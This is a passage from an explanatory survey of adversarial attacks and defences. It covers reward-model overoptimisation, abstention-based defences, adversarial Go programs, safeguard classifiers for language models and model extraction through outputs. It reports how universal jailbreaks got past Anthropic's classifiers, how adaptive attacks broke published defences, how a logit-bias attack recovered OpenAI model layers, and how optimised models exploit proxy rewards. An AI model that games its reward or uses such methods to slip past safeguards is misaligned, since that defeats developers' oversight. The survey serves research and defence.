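where α and β depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected responses and the model's usual ones. For this method the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n. Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an illustration. The gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. With 60,000 responses, d is about 3.16 and the reward falls to 1.16, although the proxy's scores suggest a further improvement.

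Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the results were known. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula.

One cause is that the search reaches responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the proxy may give longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. A classifier that becomes more confident far from its training data fails in much the same way.

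Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence is the closest equivalent to a norm bound, because it discourages the language model from moving far from its original behaviour. In these experiments, it had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

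Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much additional data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could achieve before further selection stopped helping.

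In their theoretical model, the possible gain grows roughly as

> √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. More optimisation helps only until K reaches about log M, and after that the developer needs more data. Even then the gains are slow. To double √log M, a developer with 600 comparisons would need 600⁴, or about 130 billion.

The experiments fitted this pattern well, but for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2% with the square root. The larger proxies supported the square root more clearly. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the preference labels.

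Neither study tested the optimised responses on people. The gold models also have errors, and the experiment can't detect errors that a gold model shares with its proxy. Aouad and colleagues found the best stopping point using the gold reward, which a developer normally doesn't have.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, can also over-optimise. Correcting for answer length did not prevent this and may have made it worse.

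### Can researchers measure progress?

Researchers spent a decade on attacks that make small changes to pictures, a problem that is clearly defined and can be scored automatically, and still haven't solved it. Attacks on language models are harder to define, search for and score, and companies may change the models under test without notice. Rando and colleagues therefore warn that another decade of work could pass without meaningful progress. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that the models' worst-case behaviour has barely improved.

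Schwinn and colleagues identify many of the same problems but see a chance to avoid repeating old mistakes. They want some studies to measure the strength of an attack without having to decide what counts as harmful. Researchers could begin with one narrow kind of forbidden output, such as slurs, which a program can recognise much more easily than harm in general. They could also compare search algorithms by how well they get the model to produce a harmless target output, as the experiments with nonsense prompts do.

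Another proposal is to train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input. The testers know that a working input exists, so if a search fails to find one, they know the search was too weak. With an ordinary safety-trained model, a failed search could also mean that the model is robust. A program can check whether the response contains the key, so no judge is needed.

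The main objection, which Schwinn and colleagues discuss, is that success on simple problems may not carry over to real systems. Defences against norm-bounded attacks often failed against simple colour changes. A deployed language model is also usually only one part of a system that may include safeguard classifiers and user monitoring. Models are improving so quickly that results from small open ones may soon be out of date.

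The two papers disagree less about methods than their titles suggest. Rando and colleagues also recommend well-defined problems for scientific work, and they accept looser demonstrations when the aim is to expose a clear and immediate danger. The papers still disagree about how much researchers will learn from the simple problems. The hidden-key test would be a good way to compare search algorithms. But a model whose key no known search can extract could still give harmful instructions, because keeping the key secret is a different behaviour, which the model may have learned separately.

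## What can a defender do when any input is allowed?

A classifier that must always name a digit cannot be right about random static. The simplest remedy is to let the model abstain. A model that always abstains never makes an error, so a test must also check how often the model answers ordinary inputs.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in 2018 to find out whether a model could avoid all confident errors on a very easy task. Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", under these rules:

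- The model has to classify at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures correctly and may abstain on the rest. It may also abstain on any picture from an attacker.
- Attackers get the trained model and all its code, and can submit any picture they like.
- At least three people check each submitted picture, and it counts only if all of them are certain what it shows.
- One valid picture that the model assigns to the wrong class breaks the defence.
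- The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half the prize money.

A model loses the contest if an attacker finds a single picture it gets wrong, even if it fails on only one picture in a billion. But the checkers reject drawings, toys, and birds or bicycles that are partly hidden or fill less than half the picture, so a winning model could still fail on a bicycle behind a fence.

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two were norm-bounded and the third rotated and shifted the pictures. The project page of Brown and colleagues lists each model's accuracy when it may abstain on a fifth of the pictures:

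| Model | ℓ∞ attack (SPSA) | ℓ2 attack (Boundary) | Rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network trained on ImageNet | 1.6% | 4.0% | 92.2% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence of robustness to unrestricted attacks. Brown and colleagues had shown that adding random noise to each picture and rounding the model's output to 0 or 1 easily stopped the two norm-bounded attacks. The noise keeps moving the boundary that one attack follows, and the rounding hides the small changes in probability that the other relies on. Qin and Uesato entered a more serious defence, which combined adversarial training with a method from Qin, Martens and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, but that method was also designed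 for norm-bounded changes.

The main contest seems never to have started. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were checking the perfect entry and preparing to launch, according to a copy of their notice in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. The project's code was last changed on 17 September 2020. Users later asked about the project's status and whether the contest had been abandoned, according to Ecosyste.ms' *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests*. The project's public pages contain no announcement that the contest opened or was cancelled, so it produced no evidence about whether a model can meet its standard.

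### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

If the rule for which inputs a model answers is fixed in advance, an attacker who finds one input that the model answers wrongly can submit it repeatedly and cause an error each time. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, avoid this by examining the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before choosing which ones the model should answer.

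In their setting, a learner trains a classifier h on n labelled examples from a normal source. The attacker then sees h, the training data and the learner's code, and replaces any number of the n normal test inputs with inputs of their choice. The learner sees the batch without labels or any sign of which inputs the attacker replaced, and rejects some of the inputs.

The algorithm, called Rejectron, works like this:

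1. Look for another classifier c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
2. Reject every input on which c and h disagree.
3. Repeat with the remaining inputs, and stop when no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch.

For example, suppose the correct label is 1 inside some interval of the number line and 0 outside it. The training examples labelled 1 run from 2 to 5, and the nearest ones labelled 0 are at 1.9 and 5.1. If h uses the interval from 2 to 5, it predicts 0 at 5.05, but an interval from 2 to 5.09 fits the training data equally well and predicts 1. The algorithm therefore rejects 5.05, so an attacker who fills the batch with copies of it causes no errors. Normal inputs are rarely rejected, since few fall in such a narrow gap.

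Errors are rare because the true labelling rule is one of the classifiers that the algorithm can choose as c. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it is unlikely to reject many new inputs from the same source.

With probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of the batch that the model gets wrong and the share of the original normal inputs that it would reject are at most

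> ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the allowed classifiers can label in every possible way. It is 2 for intervals, because no interval can include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 1%, both shares are at most 5.9%. With n = 1,000,000, the limit falls to about 2%. When the test inputs come from the same source as the training data, ordinary learning's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve this rate for arbitrary test inputs, and that the learner needs many test inputs as well as many training examples.

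The guarantee relies on the strong assumptions that the true labelling rule belongs to the known set of classifiers and stays the same between training and testing. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that any meaningful guarantee against chosen inputs requires some relationship between training and test labels. If the best allowed classifier has an error rate of η, a defender can't guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η, which is roughly 10% when η is 1%. The number of examples, n, must also be much larger than the VC dimension, d. When d equals n, the formula gives a limit above 100%, and large neural networks often have a VC dimension at least as large as their training set.

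The more inputs an attacker replaces, the more of the batch the model may reject. If the attacker replaces 30% of the inputs and ε* is 5.9%, the model may reject up to 35.9% of the batch, but at most 5.9% of the batch can be untouched inputs that it wrongly rejects. An attacker can cause few errors but may be able to stop the system from answering certain kinds of input. The model may also reject legitimate inputs that the training data did not cover. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans showing COVID-19, where a cluster of rejections could alert doctors to a new disease. They warn against using the method where uneven rejection would do harm, as with face classifiers trained mainly on light-skinned people.

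Many systems cannot wait for a batch of inputs. A phone, for example, has to decide at once whether to unlock. A platform, however, could accept pictures immediately and run the algorithm overnight to find those it should review. In small experiments with handwritten letters, a version of the algorithm that ignores the training labels stayed accurate. Most of the inputs it rejected were repeated errors or capital letters, which were missing from the training data.

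### When inputs arrive one at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a setting in which a model receives T inputs one at a time rather than in batches. Some inputs come from a normal source, and an attacker inserts the others. For each input, the model predicts a label or abstains. Mistakes count against it on every input, but abstentions count only on normal inputs. The model learns the correct labels but not which inputs the attacker inserted.

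*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm with a strong guarantee when the model's designer knows the distribution of normal inputs. The algorithm keeps a list of all labelling rules that fit the labels seen so far, and a number that measures how much uncertainty remains. For each new input, it works out how much uncertainty each of the two possible labels would leave. If both would leave a lot, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more.

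Each mistake therefore reduces the uncertainty by at least a quarter. The number starts below (1 + β)^d, where β is a setting that the designer chooses, and it never falls below 1, so the number of mistakes is at most

> d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

The expected number of abstentions on normal inputs is at most 2T/β. For d = 10 and a million inputs, setting β to a million allows at most 480 mistakes and an average of at most two unnecessary abstentions. Setting β to 1,000 lowers the limit on mistakes to 240 but raises the limit on average unnecessary abstentions to 2,000. These limits hold even if the attacker chooses each input after seeing all the model's earlier answers.

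Errors are much more frequent when the designer doesn't know the distribution of normal inputs. Blanchard and colleagues' algorithm then makes on the order of √(dT) mistakes and as many unnecessary abstentions, or roughly 3,200 of each in the same example, ignoring constant factors. They also proved that no algorithm can substantially reduce both numbers for every set of labelling rules. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, from earlier in 2026, had a limit that grew as T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million inputs.

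These figures assume that the attacker fixes all their inputs in advance. Against an attacker who adapts, the limit for linear classifiers with p features includes a term of the order p⁵ · (log T)⁵, where T is the number of inputs. With ten features and a million inputs, this term is about 5 × 10¹⁰, far more than the number of inputs, so the limit is not useful at that scale. The model must also be given the correct labels afterwards, at least for the inputs it answers. That is realistic for the paper's example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch, because the correct branch is soon known, but a face lock usually gets no correction after it lets in a thief.

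### Rejecting inputs that look unfamiliar

For deep networks, designers mostly rely on methods without such proofs. They can reject any input whose top probability falls below a threshold, but an ordinary network is often very confident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues tried to correct this by adding noise images to the training. For each one, their program searches nearby for the point where the network is most confident, then adjusts the parameters to lower the confidence there. This is adversarial training in which the ball is centred on a noise image and the correct response is "no class". It makes simple searches that start from noise succeed less often, but it covers only the areas around the noise images.

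An out-of-distribution detector computes a separate score for how much an input differs from the training data. For example, it may measure the distance between the network's activations for the input and those for the training examples. If the distance is large, the system abstains, even if the classifier is confident.

The two-feature model shows which inputs these methods catch and miss. Suppose that a and b both lie between −1 and 1 in the training data, and that a detector rejects every input outside this square. It catches (1000, 1994.405) and (0, −5.595), the second of which the model puts in the wrong class with 99% confidence. It misses (0.4, −1), which is on the edge of the square, even though the model wrongly puts this input in class 1 with 69% confidence.

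The designer could also require a confidence above 73.1%. No error inside the square exceeds this confidence, so the two rules together remove every error. But if normal inputs are spread evenly over the square, the model rejects about 44% of them, more than twice what the bird-or-bicycle contest would allow. The designer could find the right threshold only because they knew the true labelling rule.

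Images of static and many evolved patterns resemble the points far outside the square, so a good detector has a fair chance of catching them. A generated picture of a clear handwritten 3 is more like the point (0.4, −1), because the attacker's generator learned to imitate the training data. A detector that rejected such pictures might reject many real digits too. An unrestricted adversarial example of this kind can therefore pass the detector, since only the model's answer is unusual.

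An attacker who knows about the detector can also search for inputs that pass it, by adding its score to the loss:

> −log f(target | x) + λ · (detector's score for x)

Even meaningless inputs can get past a detector, since the detector is often a neural network with errors of its own. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner studied ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples in 2017 and bypassed all of them.

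### Training on more kinds of change

A defender who wants the model to answer correctly rather than abstain can train it on a wider range of altered inputs, because training on one kind of change often gives little protection against another. In the contest's warm-up on two classes of MNIST digits, a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method classified every clean digit correctly but misclassified every rotated or shifted one.

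In 2020, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the limit on pixel distance with a limit on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two pictures look. The attacks used in training can then recolour or warp a picture considerably, as long as its LPIPS distance from the original stays small. The resulting networks resisted several kinds of attack not used in training, and did so better than networks trained against a single norm. This improves defence against attacks that edit a photograph, but training still needs an original picture to measure from, and is affected by errors in the network that measures the distance.

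Daniel Kang and colleagues built a benchmark of unforeseen attacks, including simulated fog and snow whose settings an attacker optimises. It puts into practice Gilmer and colleagues' proposal to test models on families of change left out of training. Once the attacks are published, however, defenders can tune their methods to them, so they stay unforeseen only for a while.

Pictures made from scratch are harder to train against. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn and colleagues' retrained generators still fooled the classifier after 30 rounds. The researchers thought a generator without a distance limit was unlikely to run out of new errors to exploit. Their experiment can't rule out that a much larger classifier or many more rounds would help, but it used handwritten digits, one of the easiest image classification tasks.

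### Cleaning the input first

Purification alters each input before the classifier sees it, to try to remove whatever the attacker added. In 2022, Weili Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, which does this with a diffusion model. It mixes the picture with a moderate amount of random noise, removes the noise step by step, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier.

If ᾱ is 0.9, for example, the program multiplies the picture by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. A norm-bounded change of 8/255 shrinks to about 0.03, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, so the noise largely hides it. The diffusion model then rebuilds a natural-looking picture from the coarse structure that remains. More noise hides larger changes but also destroys more of the picture's content.

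Nie and colleagues initially reported a robust accuracy of roughly 70% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A year later, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim attacked the same defence with gradients computed through the denoising process and averaged over several random runs, and accuracy fell to roughly 50%. The first figure was too high partly because the defence is random and takes many steps, so its gradient requires a lot of computation and is hard to compute reliably. Memory requirements no longer protect the defence much either, because attackers can compute gradients through a purifier in segments, which Alotaibi and Ahmed list among the established methods for attacking image models.

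Purification seems poorly suited to unrestricted attacks even without these improvements. It moves an input towards pictures that are likely under a diffusion model, and an attacker can use a similar model to generate the input. If a classifier fails to recognise a shark lying on sand, a purifier that works perfectly will return a picture of a shark lying on sand. Purification may still help against static or small pixel changes added to a generated picture.

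### Go as a test without human judges

Results on pictures depend partly on who decides what a picture shows. The board game Go avoids this problem because its rules determine who has won. An attacker can make any legal move, so there is no original input to stay close to and no dispute about whether an input is valid.

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues kept a copy of KataGo fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary could use KataGo's network while planning its moves. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, but human amateurs could beat the adversary.

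The adversary's most effective strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups and then surround the ring. KataGo did not seem to detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. It also worked on other Go programs.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For each defence, they trained a new adversary against the defended program:

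| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions taken from the known attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against newly trained adversaries | 81% |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 78% |

The adversaries' results also depend on how many future positions the defended program searches before each move, so the small differences in those results are not enough to show which defence is better. Some defences stopped the original attack, but the new adversaries mostly won with variations on the same ring, so the programs had learned to avoid particular versions of the trick but not the general principle.

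Defenders had many advantages here. The task is narrow, a program can score every game, and KataGo can generate as many training games as its owners can pay for. It also searches through many possible moves before choosing one, while an image classifier usually produces its output in a single pass. If retraining under these conditions still lets an adversary win around 80% of games, it is unlikely to be enough for photographs or text. These three fairly natural approaches fell well short, but the experiments do not rule out a robust Go program.

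### Protecting the system around the model

A defender can also make attacks slower, more expensive or easier to notice without improving the model. The simplest way is to limit attempts. On the fingerprint reader described earlier, allowing two attempts instead of five would cut a stranger's chance of getting in from about 6% to 2.4%. Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded with a few hundred queries per picture, so an image service would have to set a strict limit or look for many similar queries. An attacker can get around a limit by spreading queries over several accounts, or by searching on a surrogate model and sending only the finished input. Query limits are also a defence against copying a model.

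Liveness checks test whether a sensor is facing a living person. A face lock may measure depth or require the person to look at the phone, which defeats a printed photograph or a screen full of static. An attacker then needs a convincing object instead of just a file. The check does not make the classifier more accurate on objects that pass it.

Human review suits decisions that can wait and be reversed, but people can check only a small share of the inputs to a large service. If a detector flags 1% of ten million pictures a day, reviewers receive 100,000 a day, and attackers can add to that number with deliberate false alarms like those made for NeuralHash.

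For language models, the main additional defense is the safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads the prompt, the response or both, and blocks the exchange if it finds forbidden content. Developers can train it on a narrow subject, such as chemical weapons, and update it without retraining the main model. A classifier that reads the response can also block a harmful one when the prompt looks like gibberish.

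Anthropic published results for such a system, called Constitutional Classifiers, in January 2025. The company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate many examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. In a test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

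A success rate of 4.4% would give an attacker about one success in every 23 attempts if the attempts were independent, so a test with fixed prompts is a poor measure of how well a defense holds up against someone who keeps trying. In a public trial in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels, and one of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question.

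A newer version followed in January 2026. A classifier that needs very little computation reads the main model's internal activations during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which evaluates the prompt and response together. Anthropic reported about 1% extra computation and a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic, or about 500 refusals per million requests, compared with the 3,800 that the first version added. These are the developer's own figures, but they suggest that extra computation and refusals of ordinary requests are no longer strong arguments against such classifiers.

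Defences have held up less well against independent attackers. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported that adaptive attackers had broken 12 published language-model defences. In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute described an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers using only whether each query was blocked. The search triggers many blocks before it succeeds. A service would miss this pattern if it judged each exchange separately, but it could notice the attacker long before the search finished if it tracked blocked queries across accounts.

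## How does copying a model through its outputs work, and what hinders it?

Someone copying a model can learn from correct answers to ordinary questions, so the service has no forbidden output to look for. This makes copying harder to notice than searching for a jailbreak.

### What counts as a copy?

Jagielski and colleagues classify extraction attacks by how closely the copy must match the original. Task accuracy extraction requires only that the copy perform the task about as well as the original. Fidelity extraction requires the copy to agree with the original on a certain kind of input, even where the original is wrong. Functionally equivalent extraction requires agreement on every possible input.

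Suppose a classifier with two classes mislabels 100 of 1,000 test pictures. A copy that mislabels a different 100 is also 90% accurate, but it agrees with the original on 800 pictures, so its fidelity is 80%. A copy that mislabels the same 100 has a fidelity of 100%, while a perfect classifier would have a fidelity of 90%. A thief would prefer the perfect classifier, but an attacker looking for inputs that fool the original would prefer the copy with the same mistakes.

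An attacker cannot determine a ReLU network's exact parameters from its outputs alone, because many sets of parameters produce the same outputs. For example, a unit with an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3 can behave exactly like one with weights of 6 and 1, and reordering the units doesn't change the outputs either. "Recovering the parameters" therefore means finding one of these equivalent sets.

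### Solving for the parameters

Each of the three queries that copied the two-feature model gave one linear equation. Jagielski and colleagues developed a similar attack on ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. As an input moves along a straight line, each logit of such a network changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off. The logit's graph bends at that point, so each bend reveals a unit.

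A network with one input and one hidden unit shows how this works:

> f(t) = 1 + 3 · max(0, 2t − 1)

An attacker who doesn't know the formula can find the bend with five queries. The outputs at t = 0 and t = 0.1 are both 1, so the graph is flat there. The outputs at t = 0.9 and t = 1 are 3.4 and 4, so the graph has a slope of 6 there. Extending the two straight pieces shows that they meet at t = 0.5, where the output should be 1. A fifth query at t = 0.5 confirms this. Any other output would mean the interval contains more than one bend, and the attacker would have to search a smaller interval.

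The change in slope, 6, is the product of the unit's input and output weights. In a network with many inputs, the attacker measures this change along each input, which gives the ratios between the unit's input weights. The attacker uses further queries to determine the signs, and can then compute the second layer by solving linear equations.

The attack took about 150,000 queries for a digit classifier with 12,500 parameters and about 1.2 million for one with 100,000. Copies of the smaller networks gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test digits, while copies of the largest disagreed with it on about two. The researchers then combined the method with ordinary training to correct numerical errors. The combined method used about 4.8 million queries and reached 99.31% fidelity on a network with 400,000 parameters.

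These results depend on the attacker seeing the raw logits as 64-bit numbers. Deeper networks are harder to copy because the attacker can't easily tell which layer a bend comes from, and small errors in the first layer grow in later ones. Some small networks are also impractical to copy exactly. A network 30 units wide can give the same output everywhere except in one tiny region. With 8-bit pixels, finding that region could take on the order of 10²⁴ (256¹⁰) queries.

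Later attacks have copied deeper ReLU networks, but according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), none of them works on production language models. These models are far larger, contain components that the attacks can't handle, and take tokens as input, which an attacker can't change by small amounts.

### Training on the answers

A more general method is to train a new network on the original's answers. The attacker doesn't always need to know the original's design, although *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites evidence that this knowledge increases fidelity.

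Jagielski and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The classifier correctly labelled 84.2% of ImageNet test pictures. They sent it about 130,000 pictures, a tenth of the ImageNet training set. The best network trained on its outputs had an accuracy of 64.5%, far below the original's but slightly above the 62.5% of a network trained in the same way on ImageNet's own labels.

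An attacker can save many queries by also training the copy on pictures they never send to the original model. In a method called MixMatch, the copy predicts labels for these pictures and trains on the predictions along with the original's answers. With 250 answers from a CIFAR-10 classifier, ordinary training produced a copy with 53.4% accuracy, while MixMatch produced one with 88.0%. With 4,000 answers, MixMatch reached 93.3%, compared with 95.75% for the original.

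More queries do not necessarily make the copy match the original model exactly. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained networks on the same answers about pictures of clothing, changing only the random choices made during training. The networks agreed on 93.4% of test pictures. Fixing every random choice the researchers could control raised agreement only to 93.7%, because graphics processors introduce tiny variations. With different random choices, agreement was lower on pictures altered by a gradient sign attack (67.1%) and on random noise (60.2%).

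### When the attacker has no data

In data-free extraction, an attacker without suitable pictures uses a program to generate the queries. In 2021, Jean-Baptiste Truong and colleagues trained a generator alongside the copy. They trained the generator to produce inputs on which the copy and the original disagree, and the copy to match the original's answers to them. As the copy improves, the generator has to find new disagreements. Training the generator requires knowing how the original's output changes with the input, which the attacker estimates by sending slightly altered versions of each query.

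With 2 million queries, Truong and colleagues copied a house-number classifier that was 96.2% accurate, and their copy was 95.2% accurate. With 20 million queries, they copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate, and their copy reached 88.1%. MixMatch reached about the same accuracy with 250 queries and the original's training pictures without their labels. The two experiments used different networks, but they suggest that relevant pictures can save an attacker many queries. At a hypothetical price of $1 per 1,000 queries, 20 million would cost $20,000 and 250 would cost 25 cents.

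The generator's task resembles an unrestricted attack, except that the generator looks for inputs on which the original f disagrees with the copy g instead of with people. An extraction query succeeds if f's answer improves g, even if the answer is wrong. If f confidently labels a picture of static "frog" and g already does the same, the picture fools f but is nearly useless as an extraction query.

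### Attacking the original through its copy

An attacker who uses a copy as a surrogate depends on transfer, meaning that an input that fools the copy also fools the original.

Jagielski and colleagues tested whether attacks built on a copy also fool the original, using copies made by their hybrid method. They ran 20 steps of PGD on each copy, with limits of 0.1 per pixel for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. Every attack that fooled a copy also fooled the original. A functionally equivalent copy should work just as well for unrestricted attacks, since it gives the same output as the original on any input.

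A rough copy can also be enough to fool the original model. In 2017, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind that returned only labels. They trained a surrogate on 6,400 queries, many of them synthetic, and used it to alter test digits by up to 0.3 per pixel. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the altered digits. The researchers also built surrogates for models hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries for each. Amazon's model then mislabelled 96.19% of the altered digits, and Google's mislabelled 88.94%. These classifiers were simple and the changes were large, so the rates can't be applied directly to modern systems.

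Unrestricted attacks through a learned copy may be less reliable because their inputs can lie far from the data used to train the copy. Networks can differ widely on such inputs, as the agreement of only 60.2% on random noise shows. An attacker could add such inputs to the extraction queries, or use a generator to keep the search among realistic pictures.

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that copies of a language model can share the original's vulnerability to adversarial examples.

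### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a production language model without training a copy. The last step of such a model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix W to give one logit for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

> logits = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt and g(p) is the list of internal numbers. Its length, h, is the model's hidden dimension, which is usually far smaller than l. LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension between 4,096 and 8,192.

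Suppose a model has three tokens and two internal numbers, u and v, and its logits are u, v and u + v. The third logit is the sum of the first two for every prompt. Anyone who sees enough outputs can work out that only two of the logits vary independently, so h must be 2.

With a real model, the attacker sends more than h random prompts and arranges the logits in a table. The table's rank, or number of independent rows, is h, but rounding errors make every row look slightly independent. The attacker therefore computes the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for a sharp drop. This method estimated the dimension h to within one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only that many dimensions.

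The same calculation gives W multiplied by an unknown square matrix. The attacker can't remove this matrix, because W and the internal numbers can change together without changing the outputs. In the tiny model, doubling u and halving every weight on it would leave the outputs the same.

The researchers knew of no production service that returned all the logits. However, OpenAI's service gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a number of their choice, called a logit bias, to any token's logit. If an attacker adds 20 to an unlikely token's logit and its log-probability is then 8 above that of a reference token, its original logit was 12 below the reference token's. Each query gives the relative logits of four tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for each prompt.

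With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on several of its models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Queries and cost to find it | Queries and cost for the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million, $1 | under 20 million, $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million, $2 | under 40 million, $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million, $200 | under 400 million, $2,000 (estimate) |
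| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million, $800 | under 400 million, $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the dimensions were correct. The dimension is a clue to a model's total size, but the researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers before it. They left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation does.

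### Learning from a language model's text

To distil a language model, a developer sends it prompts, collects the responses and trains another model to produce similar text. Zhao and colleagues distinguish general extraction, which uses a broad range of prompts, from targeted extraction, which concentrates on one ability. The developer does not need the original model's logits or any knowledge of its design.

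In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published results of distilling its own reasoning model, R1, by training a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics contest. The same starting model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. Several hundred thousand good examples can therefore transfer a valuable skill, at least to a model that is already capable.

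The most valuable examples include the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A student model can imitate every step of a page of working, but it has almost nothing to imitate in a bare answer such as "12". Many companies therefore hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary.

Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The review also found that the practice had spread from research into industry.

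### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 the US company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic alleged that each company targeted reasoning, coding or the use of software tools, and that DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model for its own training by having it grade responses.

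In April, a White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House official Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander".

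The dispute grew after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July. US officials accused the company of distilling American models to build it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a translation of the ministry's response, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

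On 8 September, three US agencies issued a joint advisory, which NSA (2026) announced. Advisory AA26-251A names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the agencies allege these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' conclusion that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

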